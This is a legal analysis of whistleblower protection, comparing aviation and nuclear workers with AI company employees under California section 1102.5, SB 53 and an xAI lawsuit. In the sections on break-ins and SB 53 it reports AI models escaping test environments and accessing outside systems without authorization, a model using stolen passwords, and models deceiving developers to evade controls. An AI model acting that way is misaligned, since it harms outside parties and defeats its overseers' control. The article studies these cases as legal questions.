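The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the test for causation in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views, so he could point to a clearer rule than most whistleblowers can under a fraud statute. He told his supervisor that two trading desk leaders were pressing him to slant his reports in favor of their business. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards and said it was cutting jobs for financial reasons.

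A jury awarded Murray about $900,000. The Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning that UBS had wanted to punish him for speaking up.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Sotomayor explained that a company breaks the law if it treats an employee worse because of a protected report, even if it bears the employee no ill will. A manager might move an analyst out of a job with SEC reporting duties because he sincerely believes the analyst would be happier elsewhere. The employee only has to show that the report was a contributing factor, and the employer can still defend itself by showing that it would have done the same without the report.

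The ruling matters for aviation too, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act borrows its burdens of proof from AIR21.

Murray's case shows that a contributing factor can still be hard to prove. In February 2025 a divided Second Circuit panel set aside his verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a report contributed to the dismissal if it "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The majority thought this wording would let Murray win by showing that such reports tend to get people fired, without showing that his report had helped to get him fired. It sent the case back for a new trial, 13 years after he lost his job.

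When the law clearly covers a report, the main dispute tends to be causation, meaning whether the company disciplined the employee because of the report. Having many safety rules does little to help employees prove this and can make it harder. A nuclear inspector who writes up defects every week has nearly always made a protected report shortly before any disciplinary action, so the timing proves little. The plant can also point to colleagues who wrote just as many reports and kept their jobs. The inspector then needs to show what particular managers knew and said about her, and the company holds most of that evidence.

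When whistleblower protection is easy to qualify for, workers may also file weaker claims. In 1997, nuclear industry officials told GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, that employees often used the NRC and Labor Department procedures for issues only marginally related to nuclear safety. Employers have an interest in saying so, but if they were even partly right, a low success rate in a heavily regulated industry may reflect who can complain as well as how the agencies treat those who do.

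### Whether something other than the rules protects these employees

Aviation and nuclear power differ from other industries in more than their number of safety rules, and any of the other differences might explain why their employees seem better protected. Both are covered by dedicated whistleblower statutes, which provide a free agency investigation and a test of causation that favors employees. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides these too, and its early record of protecting employees was dismal. A dedicated statute clearly helps someone who would otherwise have only a public-policy claim, but it cannot by itself make the content of a report qualify for protection.

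Nuclear plants also have resident inspectors, NRC staff who work at the site full time. An employee can speak to one without leaving the plant, and a manager has less to gain from silencing somebody if the regulator may find the problem anyway. But having inspectors on site was not enough at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, where allegations from people at the site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. After interviewing about 75 people in the operations department, an NRC team found that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The plant was subject to Appendix B throughout. The NRC kept returning to check on the problem, but it closed all six retaliation concerns from 2024 at the plant without substantiating any.

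Unions may also protect whistleblowers, since they can challenge a dismissal without relying on a whistleblower law. Most railroad workers belong to a union, and the railroad statute protects even good-faith reports of hazards that break no law. Yet only 14% of the 1,318 railroad determinations in OSHA's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023 were merit findings or settlements, compared with 24% for truck drivers, few of whom have a union. This is weak evidence that unions don't help, because they may win back jobs in the clearest cases and leave OSHA with the doubtful ones. Danger-based protection covers more kinds of report, but it evidently does not guarantee better results for the people who make them.

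Company safety culture is probably the hardest explanation to test. A company may have few complaints on record because it welcomes bad news and rarely retaliates, or because it has frightened its employees into silence. At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, allegations from people at the site rose from 3 to 11 in 2024, almost as sharp an increase as at Saint Lucie. NRC inspectors interviewed 179 people at Quad Cities and judged the environment for raising concerns adequate, so the two plants had quite different cultures despite similar increases in complaints.

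The data best support comparing people who have already complained to the Labor Department under similar procedures. Among them, those in heavily regulated industries have not clearly done better in recent years. Dense rules may still protect workers, because a company that knows a report is protected may decide not to fire the employee, and OSHA's complaint counts don't include firings that never happened. To measure that effect, researchers would need to follow everyone who raised a safety concern in each industry, including those who suffered no retaliation, and compare how many still had their jobs a few years later.

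## Which existing laws an AI company employee can rely on

Aviation and nuclear employees can usually cite a rule, although many still lose their cases. Since 2024, AI company employees have complained that they often have no rule to cite, because the law doesn't prohibit most of the dangers that worry them.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint widely known on June 4, 2024, when they published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the letter to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and expected to forfeit shares worth about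 85% of his family's net worth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled their vested shares and would not cancel them.

The signatories asked for promises from AI companies rather than new laws. They wanted the companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks.

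AI companies have to obey the same laws on fraud, hacking and weapons as everyone else, so the signatories' claim about the law is easy to overstate. Four concerns show how much those laws cover.

| Concern | What the employee reports | Most likely anchor rule |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dangerous release | Tests show that a model gives expert-level help towards a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway | None that clearly applies |
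| B. Skipped tests | The company releases a model without running the safety tests it had planned | None, unless the company misled somebody about the tests |
| C. Omitted result | The company's public safety report leaves out a bad test result | Consumer-deception law, and securities law if it misled investors |
| D. Break-in | A model breaks into an outside company's systems during testing | Computer-crime law |

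In each case, an employee in California reports a problem to her manager, loses her job and sues under section 1102.5(b). The table leaves out SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which legislators wrote specifically for AI.

### Why a dangerous release may break no law

Under section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, teaching someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction is a crime only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The federal ban on biological weapons also depends on what a person knows. A company that releases a model to millions of people can be fairly sure that a few of them are dangerous, but it doesn't know which ones.

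If the company's monitoring identifies a user planning an attack, and the company lets the model keep answering that user, an employee who reports this has a strong legal rule to base the report on. But that rule supports a report about the user's account, not about the model's release.

Export controls come a little closer to covering the employee's concern. The Commerce Department restricts the export of some technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins. It also requires a license to export items that the exporter knows will be used for biological weapons, and it defines knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable. But these rules generally do not control published information, and much of what a model can explain about pathogens comes from published work. The employee's best argument would be that the model gives users abroad unpublished production steps, but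 she might not know whether that is true.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair business practices, even ones that deceive nobody. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh the injury. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC apply this test to the hotel company Wyndham's allegedly poor computer security. The test works somewhat like a general duty, but it covers only injury to consumers, and most victims of a biological attack might never have used the model. A court might also doubt that an attack was likely.

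The employee could still win if her mistake about the law was reasonable. She might mistakenly think that section 842(p) applies whenever a company should know that its product will help terrorists. Her mistake would resemble that of the forklift driver Manuel Contreras, who misread the Equal Pay Act. Both laws are real statutes, and most AI engineers have no more legal training than he did. But an official had encouraged Contreras's mistake, and a jury might expect a safety specialist to have checked what the law covers.

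Some employees of AI companies may not need an anchor rule. Section 4712 of title 41 protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a similar statute covers defense contractors. An employee whose company sells models to the government could report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The company would probably argue that the danger must relate to its federal contract. If courts agreed, these statutes would give less protection to employees who report dangers from a model released to the general public.

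### When a company misleads people about its tests

An omitted result is easier to tie to a law because deception law depends on what a company tells people, not on how dangerous its product is. Merken and Scarcella explain that the FTC could act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. California's Unfair Competition Law also forbids fraudulent business practices, and the state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids companies from claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks. An employee can rely on any of these laws under Section 1102.5(b).

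Suppose a company reports that it tested a model for biological risk and found no serious problem, but omits the one test in which the model performed like an expert. An employee could reasonably believe that the report is deceptive. She would have a weaker case if the report never mentioned biological risk, because silence usually doesn't count as deception unless the company had a duty to speak.

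The FTC presumes that claims about safety matter to consumers. Business customers may also care about the omission, since they could be embarrassed or sued over a model they have built into their own products. The company might still argue, with some force, that the omission did not matter to its customers, because somebody who wants a chatbot to write emails may not care whether it could also help a terrorist.

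Skipped tests are harder to tie to an existing law because, outside the laws written for AI, no general rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. If the company told customers that it had run the tests, the employee can report the false statement. Otherwise she might cite California's negligence statute, section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But a company that has skipped a test may not have injured anyone yet. If carelessness violated section 1714 even without an injury, section 1102.5(b) would protect reports of almost any carelessness, which seems much broader than legislators intended.

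Deception law therefore protects employees best at companies that publish a lot about safety. That gives companies a reason to publish less, and Bullock and Arnold warned of a similar incentive to write weak policies. The incentive to publish less is probably weaker, since customers and investors also ask for safety information.

### When a model breaks into another company's systems

Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorization, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents.

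The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act also covers people who knowingly cause a computer to be accessed without permission. But a company can argue that nobody meant to access a real system because it believed the AI model was confined to a simulation.

A California court may have to decide whether that argument works. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated the California act and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Another state law, AB 316, bars developers from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the plaintiffs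 must still prove every element of their claim, including knowledge.

A whistleblower doesn't have to settle this question. An engineer who has seen logs of a model using stolen passwords on a stranger's server could reasonably believe that somebody had broken a computer-crime law. Her position improves once managers have read the logs, because if they then repeat the test without fixing the internet connection, they can't easily say they didn't know what might happen.

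An employee who speaks up before a break-in is in a worse position than one who reports it afterwards. If she warns that the test environment is not properly sealed off from the internet, she is describing a danger, not a violation. Her warning would be far more useful than a later report, but section 1102.5(b) might not protect it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The employees who gave those warnings may have had no hacking to report yet.

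### When securities law applies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies and of subsidiaries whose accounts are included in a public company's financial statements, so it has long covered people who work on AI at Google and Meta.

Employees of xAI could use the act once xAI's parent, SpaceX, became a public company, if SpaceX included xAI in its accounts. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and planned to go public on June 12, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

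Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on October 26, 2026, but the act covers a company only once its registration statement takes effect, which must happen before it can sell the shares. The statement had not yet taken effect on November 10, when the company began presenting the offering to investors (Anthropic, 2026). The shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (2026).

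OpenAI has put off its own listing. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports.

Even a covered employee must connect her safety concern to fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. If she reports only that her company skipped a safety test, her position would resemble that of Christian Nielsen, the fire engineer who lost because he could not reasonably tie unreviewed designs to shareholder fraud. Her claim would be stronger if she reported that the company left a result out of a safety report that investors relied on.

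A company can make such claims harder by disclosing its risks. Anthropic's prospectus warned that autonomous AI could lead to security failures and to liabilities that insurance may not cover, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). An earlier leaked version warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor or employee who has read that warning can hardly claim that the company hid the general danger.

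A general warning does not excuse a company for hiding a problem that has already occurred. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over a software flaw that had exposed users' data. Alphabet had warned investors that such problems could happen, but had not told them that it had already found one. If an AI company told investors that its models might break into other people's systems when they had already done so, an employee could point to a similar omission. She would still need to explain why the incident mattered to investors.

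An SEC rule also requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule mainly concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it fits the victim of the break-in better than the company whose model broke in.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to federal court, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager and loses her job before contacting the agency cannot use it. The act also covers private companies. OpenAI, for example, raises money from private investors, and lying to them can be securities fraud.

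For employees in California, these federal laws add less protection than one might expect, because section 1102.5(b) already protects those who report a securities violation, whether the company is public or private and whether they tell a manager or the SEC. The federal protections matter most to employees in states with weaker laws.

### The laws Devin Kim cited against xAI

Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a California court on June 9, shows how lawyers look for existing rules to base a case on when their client could not use an AI whistleblower law. The firm represents Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed on September 15, 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The complaint gives only Kim's side. The defendants, xAI and SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

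Kim alleges that in January 2025 he began warning that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening the tests for biological risk and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly called AI safety "useless".

Kim also studied Grok's treatment of racial groups and concluded that it treated them differently. In August he sent a report to xAI's legal department, and on September 12 he briefed Elon Musk. Three days later, before a planned presentation to the company's leaders, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim says that Ba kept changing his explanation. According to the complaint, Musk wanted xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but Ba ignored him.

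If this account is true, most elements of Kim's claim look strong. He made his reports to his supervisor and the head of legal, and the company fired him within 90 days of some of them. It is less clear whether those reports disclosed violations of law.

The complaint first cites section 842(p), the ban on teaching people to make weapons, and alleges that Grok would give information to users who xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. But the provision it cites requires actual knowledge of a recipient's intentions, and the complaint does not identify any user whose intentions xAI knew. Kim's warnings about weapons therefore have the same weakness as the dangerous release. He would probably need to persuade a court that he had reasonably misread the statute.

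The complaint also cites section 11549.63 of the California Government Code, which declares that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems and calls for "proactive guardrails" against risks such as bioterrorism and bias. Although this matches Kim's concerns almost perfectly, the quoted passage states a policy and does not clearly forbid a company from doing anything, so it is a doubtful basis for reporting a violation.

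Kim also makes a public-policy claim, like Richard Green's. The passage fits that claim better because it at least puts the policy in a statute. But xAI can still cite the case of James Carter, the teacher who lost partly because the statute he relied on did not clearly prohibit anything.

Consumer law gives Kim a better argument. He says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate, contrary to the Consumers Legal Remedies Act and the Unfair Competition Law. His research concerned a product that people were already using, so he did not have to predict a future attack. xAI could answer that its claims were too vague to be false, or that Kim complained about the model, not its advertising. He did not have to name a statute when he complained, but he must have believed at the time that xAI was breaking the law, so a theory his lawyers developed later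 would not be enough.

Anti-discrimination law does not help with any of the four test concerns, even Kim's report on racial bias. The main federal and state statutes forbid discrimination in particular settings, such as hiring, housing and lending, so a biased chatbot does not necessarily violate them until somebody uses it to make a decision in one of those settings. An employee who found that an employer was using Grok to reject Black applicants would have a much clearer violation to report than Kim had.

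Kim may not need every report to qualify for protection, because he only has to show that one protected report contributed to his dismissal. His bias report is more useful to him than the earlier warnings about weapons, because it went to the legal department only weeks before he lost his job.

### Whether section 1102.5 covers European law

The complaint also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a new model, Grok Code 1, to avoid safety tests required by EU rules, and that Musk had to intervene. This is the complaint's most concrete example of a company avoiding a required test. But the complaint does not allege that Kim reported it, and does not list EU law among the laws his reports concerned.

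That omission was probably sensible, because section 1102.5(b) covers state and federal statutes and "local, state, or federal" rules and regulations, but not European law. An employee in California who reported that xAI had evaded an EU test could therefore have no protection under this subdivision, even if the breach was serious.

To be protected, an employee who reports a violation of the EU AI Act would need an American law that the same conduct also broke. Mazenko, the business-jet pilot, could rely on European flight rules because an FAA regulation required operators of American aircraft to obey them. No comparable American regulation requires AI companies to obey the EU AI Act. But if a company falsely told American customers or investors that it had passed the European tests, the employee could report that under deception or securities law.

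### Why the White House accord is not an anchor rule

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. They should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems.

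A company that released a dangerous model, skipped its tests or let a model break into another company might therefore be breaking the accord. But an employee who reported this would not be reporting a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and its signatories announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, which would change the employee's position.

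Breaking a promise can violate the law if it deceives someone. The FTC has often treated companies as deceptive when they broke their own privacy policies. Suppose an AI company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but has never hired one. An employee could report that statement as a possible violation of consumer law. She would have a weaker case if the company had only signed the accord and was slow to appoint an auditor, because customers may not have relied on the signature and the accord's wording is loose.

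Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, according to Duball. That might make enforcement less likely, but it would not remove the rule that an employee could report as broken. Section 1102.5(b) requires a reasonable belief in a violation, whether or not an agency would pursue the violation.

The accord also does not expand the list of people to whom an employee can safely report. Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) says the researchers deny sharing anything with outsiders beyond what their jobs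 required. Whoever is right, section 1102.5(b) does not list private evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. An employee who gives an evaluator evidence of a real crime may have less protection than if she had given it to her manager or the government.

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles have the same limitation for whistleblowers as developers' earlier promises.

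### How trade-secret immunity depends on a violation

Employees often have to reveal confidential information to make a serious warning credible. An evaluator who found that a model could help make a biological weapon might need to show the government her test questions, the model's answers and the method that got around its safeguards. Her company could call all of this a trade secret.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers covers only disclosures about a "suspected violation of law". The immunity therefore has roughly the same limits as protection from retaliation. It should apply when an employee confidentially tells the government about a break-in or a deceptive safety report, but may not apply to skipped tests or a dangerous release unless the employee suspects the company also broke a law.

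Without an anchor rule, an employer can lawfully fire an employee for her warning and may also be able to sue her over the evidence she used to support it.

The act covers suspected violations, so an employee does not have to prove one, and it covers investigating a violation as well as reporting it. If she suspects that a release breaks weapons or export law, she could therefore show a lawyer the evidence in confidence to find out whether she is right. She should still be careful about how much she takes. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's trade-secret claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer. He said he was reporting illegal conduct, but the court needed evidence of what the documents contained and how he meant to use them before it could decide whether he was immune.

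## How far California's SB 53 closes the gap

After vetoing SB 1047, which contained a general duty of care, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most powerful AI models. Legislators turned that advice into SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as much narrower than the vetoed bill. SB 53 neither forbids companies from releasing a dangerous model nor requires them to take reasonable care. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

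The law gives frontier developers new duties, and any employee in California can report a breach of them under section 1102.5(b). It also adds section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a rule.

### The duties that SB 53 created

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

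The most important of these duties, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models it uses only internally.

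A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

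All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

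The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no transparency report faces no penalty under SB 53. Section 1102.5(b) still protects employees who report the omission, because it doesn't require that a violation carry a penalty.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law's major success is that employees can report more safety issues. Before 2026, an employee who knew that her company had ignored its own safety policy usually had to look for a customer or investor the company had deceived. She can now report the broken policy itself. The federal trade-secret immunity should also cover her if she confidentially gives the evidence to a government official, since she is reporting a suspected violation of law.

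### Rules that a company can rewrite

SB 53's requirement that companies have a framework is a management-based rule, so its effect depends on what each company writes. SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals because it makes the plan binding. But it does not require the plan to be adequate, whereas Appendix B does require this of test programs at nuclear plants. If a framework commits the company only to watching for biological misuse after it releases a model, an employee who considers this reckless cannot report it as a breach of the framework.

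A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, a company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test every model for biological risk before release. If the experts are running late, the company could delete the promise on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. An employee who complained on Wednesday might be reporting a breach of a rule that no longer existed.

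She would probably still be protected if the old version was on the company's website and nobody had told her of the change, because her belief would be reasonable. She could also argue that the company has to comply with whatever framework it has published. If the company publicly justifies the change by citing new research, but she has seen messages showing that managers only wanted to meet a deadline, she could also report the justification as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

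Having to explain changes in public therefore discourages the crudest rewriting, but it does less to discourage vague drafting. A framework that promises "appropriate" testing is harder to violate than one that names a test, and a company whose framework is vague from the start never has to justify a change.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework began within weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required such a model to have special safeguards against behavior like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI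 had released it without them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

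Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already had the top scores on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute shows why an employee should not have to prove a breach. An OpenAI employee who shared the Midas Project's reading and told a manager would have had a good claim to protection under section 1102.5(b), since a lawyer outside the company read the text the same way and OpenAI called it ambiguous. An employee who refused to work on the release would have been in a weaker position, because a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

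Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". This fairly describes the law's main duty but leaves out incident reports.

### Which employees can report a danger

Section 1107.1 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting what she reasonably believes is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk that the company's work creates. It also protects covered employees who report a breach of SB 53's other duties.

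Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes an evaluator who tests models for biological risk and excludes a salesperson who overhears the results, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide about many people in between. Information-security staff have a good argument that they are covered, because the Labor Code counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. On the narrowest reading, the definition would cover only safety-team members who work on catastrophic risks. The definition also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models.

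An earlier version of the bill was broader. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* described the pending bill as protecting employees in general who reported catastrophic risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Every employee can report a company's breach of its safety framework or a misleading safety report, so "illusion" is too strong for the law as a whole, but it is closer to the truth for an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger that breaks no law. She could try a public-policy claim based on section 1107.1, but the *Dutra* decision suggests that a court would apply the section's limits to that claim too.

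The law also limits who can receive a report. Covered employees can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They cannot report a danger that breaks no law to the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports there. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list omits journalists and outside evaluators.

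### How catastrophic the danger must be

The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by the size of the harm and how it would happen. The company's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

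- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates, such as a model giving fatal medical advice to hundreds of patients, one at a time. The list also excludes many deliberate crimes. If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital network, a human is supervising the attack, so the second item would not apply however many people died. An employee who warns that the model is unusually good at such attacks may have no protection under section 1107.1, although the warning could qualify under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act pending in Congress.

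SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company whose model explains how to grow a pathogen would probably point to published papers. The evaluator could answer that the papers leave out practical steps the model supplies, or that nobody without training could follow the papers. The second argument is less certain, because the exclusion depends on whether the information is public, not whether people can use it.

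The Institute for Law & AI worries that the harm threshold will discourage reports because employees cannot calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill. It notes that a literal reading of the threshold would exclude a risk of 49 deaths. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the threshold is met, and the definition does not require the disaster to be likely, so a small chance of an epidemic could be foreseeable and material. In that respect, SB 53 may protect warnings about improbable disasters better than the test in Teresa Chambers's case, in which the court refused to protect warnings about speculative or improbable harm. A California court could still read the word "specific" in SB 53 as imposing a similar limit.

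### The internal channel and what a court can order

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. A manager therefore cannot easily hide a report from the directors.

An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified. If only three people ran a test, a report about it may point to them, and the law does not expressly prohibit a company from looking for the author. The Institute for Law & AI also found that the reporting channel and the ban on retaliation have different standards. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company identifies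 an employee whose concern was sincere but unreasonable, she may have no claim under section 1107.1.

The rules for lawsuits, which FindLaw reproduces, are fairly generous to employees. The test for causation is the same as under section 1102.5, and a court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Early relief could be worth more to an employee than a larger award at the end, since cases can last for years. John Barnett spent more than seven years without a ruling on his complaint against Boeing.

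Section 1107.1 does not contain the 90-day presumption of retaliation, so an employee who reports a danger but no violation may not get that presumption. The state's fine for retaliation is also small. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it is at most $10,000, while a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework. Damages and legal fees probably deter retaliation more than the fine does.

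### The four test concerns under SB 53

The table applies SB 53 to the four concerns that had few anchor rules in older law. It assumes the employer is a large frontier developer, the model exceeds the computing threshold, and the employee tells her manager.

| Concern | As a breach of SB 53 (any employee) | As a danger (covered employees only) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dangerous release | Protected if the release breaks the company's framework | Probably protected |
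| B. Skipped tests | Protected if the framework promised the tests | Doubtful without other evidence of danger |
| C. Omitted result | Probably protected | Depends on what the result showed |
| D. Break-in | Depends on the framework and on how the model behaved | Doubtful unless a similar break-in could be catastrophic |

The dangerous release is the case that section 1107.1 fits best. The evaluator has measured expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is the first item on the law's list, and an epidemic could easily kill more than 50 people. She does not need a rule against the release to report it. An engineer on another team who saw the same results would need one, and the only possible source is the company's framework. The engineer can report a violation if the company promised in its framework not to release a model with that ability until certain safeguards work, but not if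 the framework allows the release.

SB 53 makes the most difference for employees who report skipped tests. Previously, no general law required the tests. Now, if a company's published framework promises them, releasing the model without them is a violation that any employee can recognize from a blank test record. But a detailed internal test plan may not be part of the framework. The employee would then have to argue that the framework commits the company to following that plan. Reporting a missing test as a danger is harder than reporting it as a violation, because a missing test shows only that nobody knows whether the model is safe.

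An employee who reports the omitted result no longer has to show that customers or investors cared about it. Large developers must summarize the results of their risk assessments, and leaving out a bad result could make the summary misleading. The company might reply that every summary leaves something out. The law also lets it redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe what it has redacted and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If the report doesn't indicate that anything is missing, the company will find it hard to defend the omission as a redaction.

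SB 53 adds little that applies to the break-in. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that steals passwords from a stranger's server has not necessarily deceived its developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions recent assessments that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like those OpenAI disclosed.

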